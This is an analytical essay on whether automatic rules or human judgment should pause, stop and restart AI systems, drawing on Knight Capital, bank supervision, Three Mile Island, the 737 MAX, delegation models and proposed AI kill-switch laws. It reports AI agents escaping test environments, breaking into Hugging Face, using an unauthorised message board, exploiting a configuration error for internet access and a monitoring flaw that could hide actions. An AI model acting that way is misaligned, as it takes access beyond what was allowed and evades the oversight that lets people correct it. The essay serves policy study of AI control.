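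Amodei proposes slowing the rivals by other means. InfoCom reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to remote data centres. He also wants stronger protection for model weights and trade secrets, and tougher measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks these controls would preserve the American lead over Chinese models, which he puts at six to 12 months in general, and give companies room to be careful. For American rivals, he relies on the law itself, which would apply to every company at the frontier.

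Whether the United States can accept a pause depends largely on the size of its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind. If China kept its own pace, a two-month delay in automating AI research would use up about a third of that lead. But Chinese companies also learn from American models and methods, so a US slowdown would give them less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn this way. It concludes that limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

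That supports Amodei's view on waits of a few months, but not his larger claim that domestic rules are enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

Such an agreement would be hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's September proposal with Cold War arms treaties, which limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside a company could check a waiting period more easily than a rate of progress, because a waiting period has a start date that they could compare with logs of which model did which work. Amodei wants evaluators with roughly that access in every American frontier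 company, but a US law can't require Chinese companies to admit them.

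## The case for taking the decision away from people

Somebody has to decide when a system should stop, either in advance by writing a rule or at the time, unless the system uses a fixed waiting period. The argument for deciding in advance has four premises: people are too slow, the people who decide also lose something by stopping, others believe a promise to stop only if its maker can't reconsider it, and engineers can test a fixed rule before they need it. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the premises don't all support the same kind of rule.

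### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight sent customers' orders to the exchanges through an automatic router, which split large orders into small ones. In the last days of July, the firm installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The eighth server still held code for a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once an order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old feature. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old feature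 on. When trading began at 9:30 a.m., orders with that switch set caused the eighth server to send small orders without stopping.

The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the faulty feature, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and wasn't linked to the router, so it couldn't stop the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within a second and $100 million within 41 seconds. Even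 a very generous automatic limit would have prevented most of the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

While looking for the cause, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had the old code and began to run it too. This was a revert, and an automatic revert could easily have caused the same problem, because a rule that restores the previous version when losses pass a limit is only safe if the previous version is. A rule that disconnected the router would have worked without anyone knowing the cause. The case therefore supports an automatic stop more clearly than an automatic revert.

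The stop that Knight needed was a shutdown, though, because a pause on new code would have left the eighth server trading.

### How much speed matters

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation at Knight could have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode, but such a check catches only the mistakes it covers. Once the fault was live, the staff had to diagnose it while losing about $10 million a minute, and acting on their best guess made the problem worse.

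A stronger objection is that many systems act more slowly than Knight's did. The airline's agent makes one change every 36 minutes, and the 4-of-20 rule takes about 23 changes to detect a revert rate of 20%. A person who took an hour to respond would add fewer than two changes to that delay. If the agent made 4,000 changes a day instead of 40, it would make about 167 in that hour. For a slow agent, the choice of window matters far more than whether a person or a program acts on the alarm.

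People can also be slow to act because they don't recognise warning signs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board or why it mattered. The investigation that uncovered the break-in began with an alert on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first signs. Responding faster to alarms would not have shortened this delay, because nobody had treated the signs as an alarm.

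OpenAI has since adopted a rule for the most serious alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this as an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the teams do the pausing. The rule still changes the default, because the activity now stops if the teams are unsure. Thirty minutes may be too long for some faults (at Knight it would have cost about $300 million). OpenAI wants to reach "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe ones. Nolan also reports that Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and then alerts a person.

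### Who pays for stopping

Even people with plenty of time may be reluctant to stop something. Before 1991, US bank supervisors had wide discretion over how to handle weak banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases in which banks were struggling to meet minimum standards for capital, which absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors or their insurer have to. Supervisors preferred to work informally with the banks, and in about half of the cases neither the capital nor the underlying problem improved. GAO concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. Banks were more likely to improve after the strongest measures, but supervisors chose where to use those, so the comparison doesn't establish that the measures caused the improvement.

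Supervisors' incentives plausibly explain the behavior in GAO's figures. When a supervisor restricts a bank's business, the trouble is immediate and everyone knows who caused it. If the supervisor waits, the bank may recover, but if it doesn't, the deposit insurance fund pays more later.

In 1991, GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices. Later that year, Congress passed a law that created prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to sort banks into five categories by their capital and take increasingly severe steps as a bank drops from one category to the next.

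The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. More than 300 banks failed, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that from 2008 on, every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. This suggests that the rule acted too late to save money on the failures, but the comparison leaves out the banks that recovered, so it doesn't show that the rule was useless.

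The cause was the rule's use of capital as its trigger. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before they reduce a bank's capital, and by the time capital falls below the limit, the bank may be past saving. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (OIG, 2011) also found that supervisors had applied the rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited its effect.

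Supervisors were free to act before the trigger, and they knew which banks were in trouble. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. Yet GAO found that in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before the bank failed or hit the capital trigger. GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider more triggers, including earlier ones. The rule was badly chosen and failed, but the episode is poor evidence that people with the same information would have done better.

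### OpenAI's pauses

An AI company has a stronger conflict of interest than a bank supervisor, because it decides whether to stop and also loses time and sales if it does. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and no outside rule forced it to.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. It had halted reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

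The second pause began on 25 September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) connects the pause to a different incident that month, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Training resumed on 1 October.

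These decisions count against the second premise, at least in its strong form, because people with good reasons to continue did stop. OpenAI says that its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. It doesn't claim to have lost ground to competitors, but it paused at an awkward time. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Liu also reports that chief executive Sam Altman expected the August pause to affect later releases.

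Discretion also allowed OpenAI to respond to behaviour that a fixed trigger could easily have missed. In one incident described in Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, agents took freely available information connected with the SEC and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. A breaker designed to detect stolen data would not have tripped, because the information was already public.

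But both pauses came after agents had already escaped their limits, and the first came long after a team had seen signs of trouble. A company that stops some of its training for two weeks also hasn't shown that it would stop for a year, which would cost far more. Outsiders can't count the times when managers considered a pause and carried on. Some online commenters quoted by Liu suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, which is hard to disprove from outside. Human judgment worked in these cases, but late, so they are neither a clear failure nor a clear success.

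Stopping a training run may harm the public as well as the company. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A company can weigh the possible harm to the public more fairly when it sets the limit, months before any particular run is at stake, than when a run is waiting and investors are asking about growth.

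### Promises that can be taken back

Self-interest isn't needed for a promise to fail. In 1977, two economists showed that even a government that knows the effects of its policies, and wants only what is best for society, can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule. The problem is called time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain:

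1. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and intends not to build dams and levees.
2. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes better than letting them flood.
3. People can foresee this, so they build.
4. The government builds the levees, and ends up with the expensive outcome it wanted to avoid.

A law against building on the flood plain prevents this. Patents have a similar logic. Once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone may copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would give people less reason to invent.

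In the mathematical version, π₂ is the later policy, *x*₁ is what people do before it, *x*₂ is what they do after it, and *S* measures how well society does. The functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how people respond. A government that decides at the time treats *x*₁ as settled, so it chooses the policy for which

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that chooses in advance also counts the effect of the expected policy on *x*₁:

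∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂π₂) + (∂*X*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

If people adjust to the policy they expect, and their adjustment makes a difference to society, then the extra term is not zero and the best decision at the time is not the best rule.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker considers the whole future, so short-sightedness isn't the cause. But by the time of the later decision, people have already acted on their expectations, and nothing makes the policymaker count the decision's effect on those expectations. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that Milton Friedman's earlier argument for rules relied instead on policymakers having imperfect information and tools.

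The same problem arises with a breaker if people behave differently because of it. Suppose the team that develops the airline's agent can spend $1,000 a month on extra tests, which cut the chance of a serious fault that month from 50% to 10%. After a fault, a pause costs the airline $20,000 in delayed improvements, while carrying on costs $12,000 in mistaken refunds, so a manager who decides at the time will carry on. The team expects this and skips the tests, and faults cost an average of 50% × $12,000 = $6,000 a month. If the pause is automatic, the team runs the tests to protect its own releases, and the average monthly cost is $1,000 + 10% × $20,000 = $3,000. Committing to the pause therefore halves the average cost, even though pausing is more expensive than carrying on once a fault has occurred.

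The automatic pause works only because the team runs the tests to avoid it. If the team skipped them anyway, the pause would cost an average of $10,000 a month, and leaving the decision to the manager would be cheaper. An agent that rewrites its own prompts may not adjust to the prospect of a pause. The argument therefore applies mainly to the people around the system, such as its developers, their investors and rival companies.

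A company that promises to pause can later withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for developing more dangerous models, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This may have been a reasonable response to competition, since a company that stops alone may achieve little. But anyone who relied on the original pledge was relying on Anthropic not to change its mind.

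The change didn't stop Anthropic from pausing. Nolan reports that it halted training of some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after its own agents had taken unauthorised actions. A company can pause without a pledge, but a pledge it can withdraw gives rivals little reason to pause too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman has discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with other companies, but that agreement may be difficult. Each company would have to trust the others to keep to the agreement when pausing became expensive.

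Automation doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the owner of a breaker can usually switch it off or raise its limit. An irrevocable rule would be worse in some ways, since nobody could correct a mistake in it. A compromise is to let the owner change the rule, but only after a delay of, say, three months or with the consent of someone outside the company. The owner can then learn from experience but can't escape the stop currently in force.

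### Testing the rule before it is needed

The airline's engineers can test a fixed rule on old logs, but they can't test a manager's judgment that way, because a manager who reads about a past incident already knows how it ended. Drills help, but they show how people behave when they suspect a drill.

OpenAI ran a test of this sort after the Hugging Face incident, applying its monitoring system to records of the agents' reasoning. It reports that the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour, so the result probably overstates how well the system would detect a new kind of incident. The test also covered only the alert. The team would still have had to decide that the alert was genuine, or let the 30 minutes run out and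 then pause.

In banking supervision, fixed rules have been easier to audit than discretionary decisions. Because the capital limits were fixed, GAO could count the banks that crossed them and compare what happened next. It also tested other possible triggers on the same banks and found that measures of loan quality and liquidity helped predict failure. The supervisors' discretionary actions were harder to study. GAO decided it couldn't rely on the agencies' enforcement data without further checks, partly because three of the four agencies didn't separate actions related to a bank's soundness from other actions in their data.

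An audit is of limited use if nobody acts on it. GAO and others had pointed out since the 1990s that capital was a late indicator, but the trigger based on it was still in place when the crisis came. Auditors can also ask the wrong question. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's trading controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the SEC's requirements. According to the SEC, the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without checking whether other systems could send bad orders too.

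Human discretion has the same weakness, because people don't prepare for faults they haven't imagined. But outsiders can check a written rule for gaps, and they have no comparable way to inspect a decision that nobody has made yet. Anyone who asked which of Knight's limits could stop the router would have found that none could.

### Stopping and starting again

The case for automating restarts is much weaker. Knight lost $10 million for each minute it was late in stopping, but restarting late would have lost it only the business it missed while disconnected. A late restart could be serious for a hospital or a power grid, but when an agent has only stopped changing itself, a delay of an hour or two usually does little harm.

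A good restart rule is also harder to write than a good stop rule, because it has to establish that the cause of the problem has gone, not just detect that something is wrong. If a timer had reconnected Knight's router after 15 minutes, the old code would have started trading again unless someone had already found it.

The incentive problem still applies, though, because the people who lose money during a pause have a reason to end it early. That supports giving the restart decision to someone else, rather than removing people from it. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported, which left the company to judge its own confidence. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It announced the restart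 three weeks afterwards, The Straits Times reported. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of such ad hoc decisions.

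Automatic restarts make sense when a mistake is cheap. In the airline's figures, about 17% of trips come from a real fault, which costs $100 an hour and takes about 14 hours to trip the breaker again. If engineers investigate every trip, each one costs $2,000. If the breaker restarts the agent after the first trip and calls the engineers only after a second, the average cost is about 17% × ($1,400 + $2,000) ≈ $580. The automatic restart stops being worthwhile when an undetected fault costs more than about $700 an hour, an amount that Knight's fault passed in well under a second.

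## The case for keeping human judgment, and ways to divide authority

Defenders of human discretion want people to have a say in stopping a system as well as in restarting it. They argue that nobody can list every situation in advance. A rule written before the cases arise will probably cover some that it shouldn't and miss others. In September 2026, Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast vote on a bill that would require advanced AI models to have a kill switch (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions.

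People also know things that the metric doesn't measure. Suppose a snowstorm closes an airport and customers start asking the airline's agent harder questions. The share of cases it solves falls, whichever version is running. The revert rule undoes the latest change, while an engineer who has seen the weather would keep the change.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. This argues strongly against an automatic shutdown but only weakly against a pause, because a paused agent keeps serving customers. A pause also answers some of Paul's worry, since a rule doesn't have to anticipate every situation if its response is harmless in nearly all of them. A person's extra knowledge is harder to replace, but it takes time to use, and the person may not want what the organisation wants.

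### When a fixed rule beats a person

Economists have a simple model of this trade-off. Let θ be the best response in a given case, such as the number of hours the airline should pause its agent, and let *a* be the response someone chooses. The loss from a mistake is (*a* − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The best response varies from case to case, with mean μ and variance σ².

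A fixed rule gives the same response every time. The best it can do is *a* = μ, which costs

E[(μ − θ)²] = σ²

on average. A decision-maker who sees θ but leans away from it by a bias *b* chooses *a* = θ + *b*, which costs *b*² every time. If waiting for that decision costs a further *c*, the rule is better when

*b*² + *c* > σ².

Suppose the right pause for the airline's agent is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 22 hours, depending on the cause, and that a pause *h* hours too long or too short costs $20 × *h*². A fixed 12-hour pause then costs $667 on average. A manager who can see the cause restarts the agent three hours too early because the sales team wants its improvements, which costs $180. A real fault also continues for the hour the manager takes to respond, which costs another $100. The manager's discretion therefore costs $280 in total, less than half as much as the fixed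 pause.

If the agent makes 4,000 changes a day instead of 40, and a fault still costs $60 per change, the same hour of delay costs $10,000 and the fixed rule is far better. The manager would have to respond within about three minutes to beat it. A stronger bias can also make the rule the better choice, even when the manager responds without delay. A manager who restarts six hours too early costs the airline $720, which is more than the rule costs.

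### Limits on what a person may choose

Bengt Holmström developed the economic theory of delegation in work published in 1977 and 1984. He asked which choices a boss should let a better-informed subordinate make. The boss can allow a limited range of choices instead of dictating one response or giving the subordinate complete freedom. For example, if the manager tends to restart too early, the airline can set a minimum pause and let the manager decide whether to extend it.

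The best minimum pause equals the average of the right pauses in the cases where the minimum takes effect. If a manager ends pauses 3 hours too early, the best minimum is 5 hours, because it takes effect when the right pause is between 2 and 8 hours, and the average of those is 5. If the manager ends pauses 8 hours too early, the best minimum is 10 hours.

| Who chooses the length of the pause | Average cost, bias of 3 hours | Average cost, bias of 8 hours |
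|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: always 12 hours | $667 | $667 |
| Manager, with no limits | $180 | $1,280 |
| Manager, above the best minimum | $144 | $597 |

The figures leave out losses caused by delay. The minimum does better than both alternatives in each column. If the bias reaches ten hours, the best minimum is 12 hours and it always binds, so the arrangement becomes the fixed rule.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos reached a similar result in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They studied people who want to save but expect to be tempted to spend, and who may also have a real need for the money that nobody else can verify. Under certain conditions on how those needs vary, the best rule is to require a minimum level of saving and let people choose freely above it. This handles time inconsistency better than banning all later decisions, because it removes only the choices most likely to come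 from temptation.

A boss could also keep the decision and ask the subordinate for advice. But a subordinate who wants a short pause has a reason to understate the problem. The boss expects this and discounts the advice, so some information gets lost. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that the boss does better to hand over the decision if the subordinate's bias is small compared with the boss's own uncertainty. A company board has this problem when it asks a product team how long a pause should last. The board can let the team decide within limits, or get information from someone with no stake in the release.

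The basic model favors human judgment in one respect, because it assumes that the person deciding reads the situation correctly. If that reading contains a random error with variance *v*, the expected loss under discretion is *b*² + *v* + *c*. The model also oversimplifies breakers, which respond to a measurement and can fail badly when that measurement is wrong.

### Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

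At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

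About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and they had been trained never to let it fill up. They switched off one pump and sharply cut the flow from another. But the reactor was losing water through a leak that continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

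The operators cooled the reactor too little because they misunderstood the situation. Bias doesn't explain the mistake, since they had no interest in undercooling it. Within days, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of the same design to leave such pumps running until temperatures or flows met stated conditions. Operators could still override the automatic system, but only if specific measurements supported the decision.

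On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, an automatic system on a Boeing 737 MAX acted on false data from a faulty sensor. The software, called MCAS, was meant to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on their controls, but it could act again five seconds after they let go. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

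The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight faced the same fault in March 2019. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, as Boeing now advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull.

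An override should be hard when the automatic action is fairly safe even if mistaken, and quick and complete when the action itself can do serious harm. Three Mile Island seems to support harder overrides, because unneeded cooling water would have been a nuisance compared with a melted core. The 737 MAX seems to support easier ones, because an unneeded push on the nose could bring down the aircraft. Two accidents can't show how often people are right to intervene. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the trim motor and landed safely.

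For the airline's agent, a mistaken pause only delays improvements, so the airline can make pauses hard to lift. Automatic reverts could behave more like MCAS. If the verifier breaks and gives every version a low score, the system may undo one change after another until it reaches a version weeks old. Pausing new changes wouldn't prevent this, because a pause leaves reverts running. The airline needs a limit on consecutive reverts, a second measurement before the limit is reached, and a switch that stops reverts.

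### Four ways to divide authority

The person who stops a system, the person who restarts it and the person who sets the limit don't have to be the same. Four common arrangements use this:

| Arrangement | Weakness it removes | Weakness it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may stop the system, but only named people may restart it | A warning has to travel up to a manager before anything happens | Needless stops, and any bias in the people who restart |
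| An override needs two people or a written reason | One person can act in haste or self-interest | Mistakes that both people share, and reasons invented afterwards |
| The rule acts first, and a person reviews it within a set time | The fault continues while someone decides | False trips last until the review, which may be careless |
| The owner may change the rule only while nothing is tripped | The owner can raise the limit to escape a stop | A bad limit stays in force during the stop, and the owner can loosen it beforehand |

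Letting anyone stop the agent causes little disruption if people rarely use the power. If 20 employees each pause it once a year without good reason, the airline gets 20 needless pauses, compared with about 30 false trips a year from the 4-of-20 rule. But the power helps only if people recognise an emergency, which the OpenAI team failed to do when it noticed the unauthorised message board.

Requiring two people to approve an override helps less than it appears to, because the same information can mislead both. Suppose each of two engineers would approve 20% of unjustified overrides. If their mistakes are independent, they would both approve only 4%. But if a misleading screen fools them both in 10% of cases, and each one's overall error rate is still 20%, they would both approve about 11%. At Three Mile Island, a second signature from someone in the same control room would probably have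 made little difference. Ideally, the second person should have a different source of information.

Requiring a second signature also blocks some justified overrides. If two engineers each independently recognise 90% of them, requiring both to sign blocks 19%, compared with 10% when only one has to. Requiring a written reason instead causes less delay and gives auditors something to check later, but someone who is confident and wrong can easily write one.

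Having the rule act first is the best of the four arrangements for a fast agent. When the agent makes 4,000 changes a day, an immediate pause avoids the $10,000 cost of waiting an hour. The manager can then look at the cause and choose the length of the pause, which leaves only the $180 cost of the manager's bias. A fixed 12-hour pause would cost $667. If the airline's engineers also review every pause within four hours, the 2.5 false trips a month stop improvements for at most ten hours instead of 25.

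However, the review has to be real. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy quoted in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check an agent's work in time. He suggests judging human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. The airline also has to decide what happens if nobody has looked within the four hours. If the agent restarts by default, the review is optional in practice. Keeping it paused is safer, but gives people annoyed by false trips a reason to approve restarts quickly.

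A ban on changing the rule during a stop prevents managers from loosening it to get a waiting release out. It is weaker than the three-month delay suggested earlier, since a manager who expects trouble can raise the limit beforehand. The ban also requires a separate way to restart the agent after a false trip. Otherwise, a broken verifier could keep the agent paused while nobody is allowed to correct the rule.

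### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a law that would divide authority between companies and the government (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026).

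The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill in the US House of Representatives. The version Lieu posted, dated ten days before the bill was introduced, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to an earlier version.

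The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- An AI system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It behaved in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
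- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without authorisation.

Despite its name, the bill leaves the decision to a person instead of an automatic breaker. The secretary has to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, decide whether an incident has happened, and choose a "proportionate" response. Even then, the secretary "may" act but doesn't have to. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order.

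The list of incidents shows how hard it is to write a trigger in advance. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach behind the bill began in a test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that this was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. It is also unclear how the words about unauthorised changes apply to self-modifying systems. If an operator lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, and the agent deletes the instruction to ask before cancelling a booking, the operator may have authorised that edit without meaning to.

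Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. He also expects officials to misuse it, and companies to meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is convincing against the emergency orders, since three officials can't confer within the minutes that mattered at Knight Capital. It is less convincing against requiring a working off switch, which would let the company itself act sooner. The orders are more useful against a company that can stop its system but doesn't want to. In the delegation model, they reduce the bias *b* but raise the delay cost *c*.

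A company that ignored an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Liu's figure for OpenAI's second-quarter revenue works out to about $74 million a day, so a large company might find it cheaper to ignore the order and pay the fine. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court, which may be the stronger threat.

The bill covers stopping in much more detail than restarting. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to reply. The order stays in force throughout, and if the secretary doesn't reply, the request is treated as denied. This is the arrangement of stopping first and reviewing later, except that the official who gave the order also reviews it. The company can seek an independent review in a federal appeals court. The posted text doesn't specify when an order expires or what a company must show to have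 it lifted.

Two rival bills divide the authority differently. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Paul blocked, would leave the switch with the companies. They could act faster than the government, but they lose money by stopping. The Frontier Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could then act before an incident, but somebody would have to predict the catastrophe.

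In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't, the bill lapses in early January 2027 and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress and may find some Republican support, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the AI industry.

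### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits before any emergency. On 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive level of capability. The proposal builds on an essay that Pachocki published eight days earlier (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

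In that essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*. Lower is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction. He gives these scores on OpenAI's own code:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do, or might do |
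|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason usefully in steps |
| About 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wants the industry to specify in advance what "well enough" means. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set the limit or a date.

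A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to automate, but it would miss large gains in capability. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason in steps makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A breaker based only on perplexity would have registered almost no progress in that time. Scores also depend on the text a company tests on and how it splits that text into pieces. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08, so a small difference in method could determine whether a company has crossed a limit.

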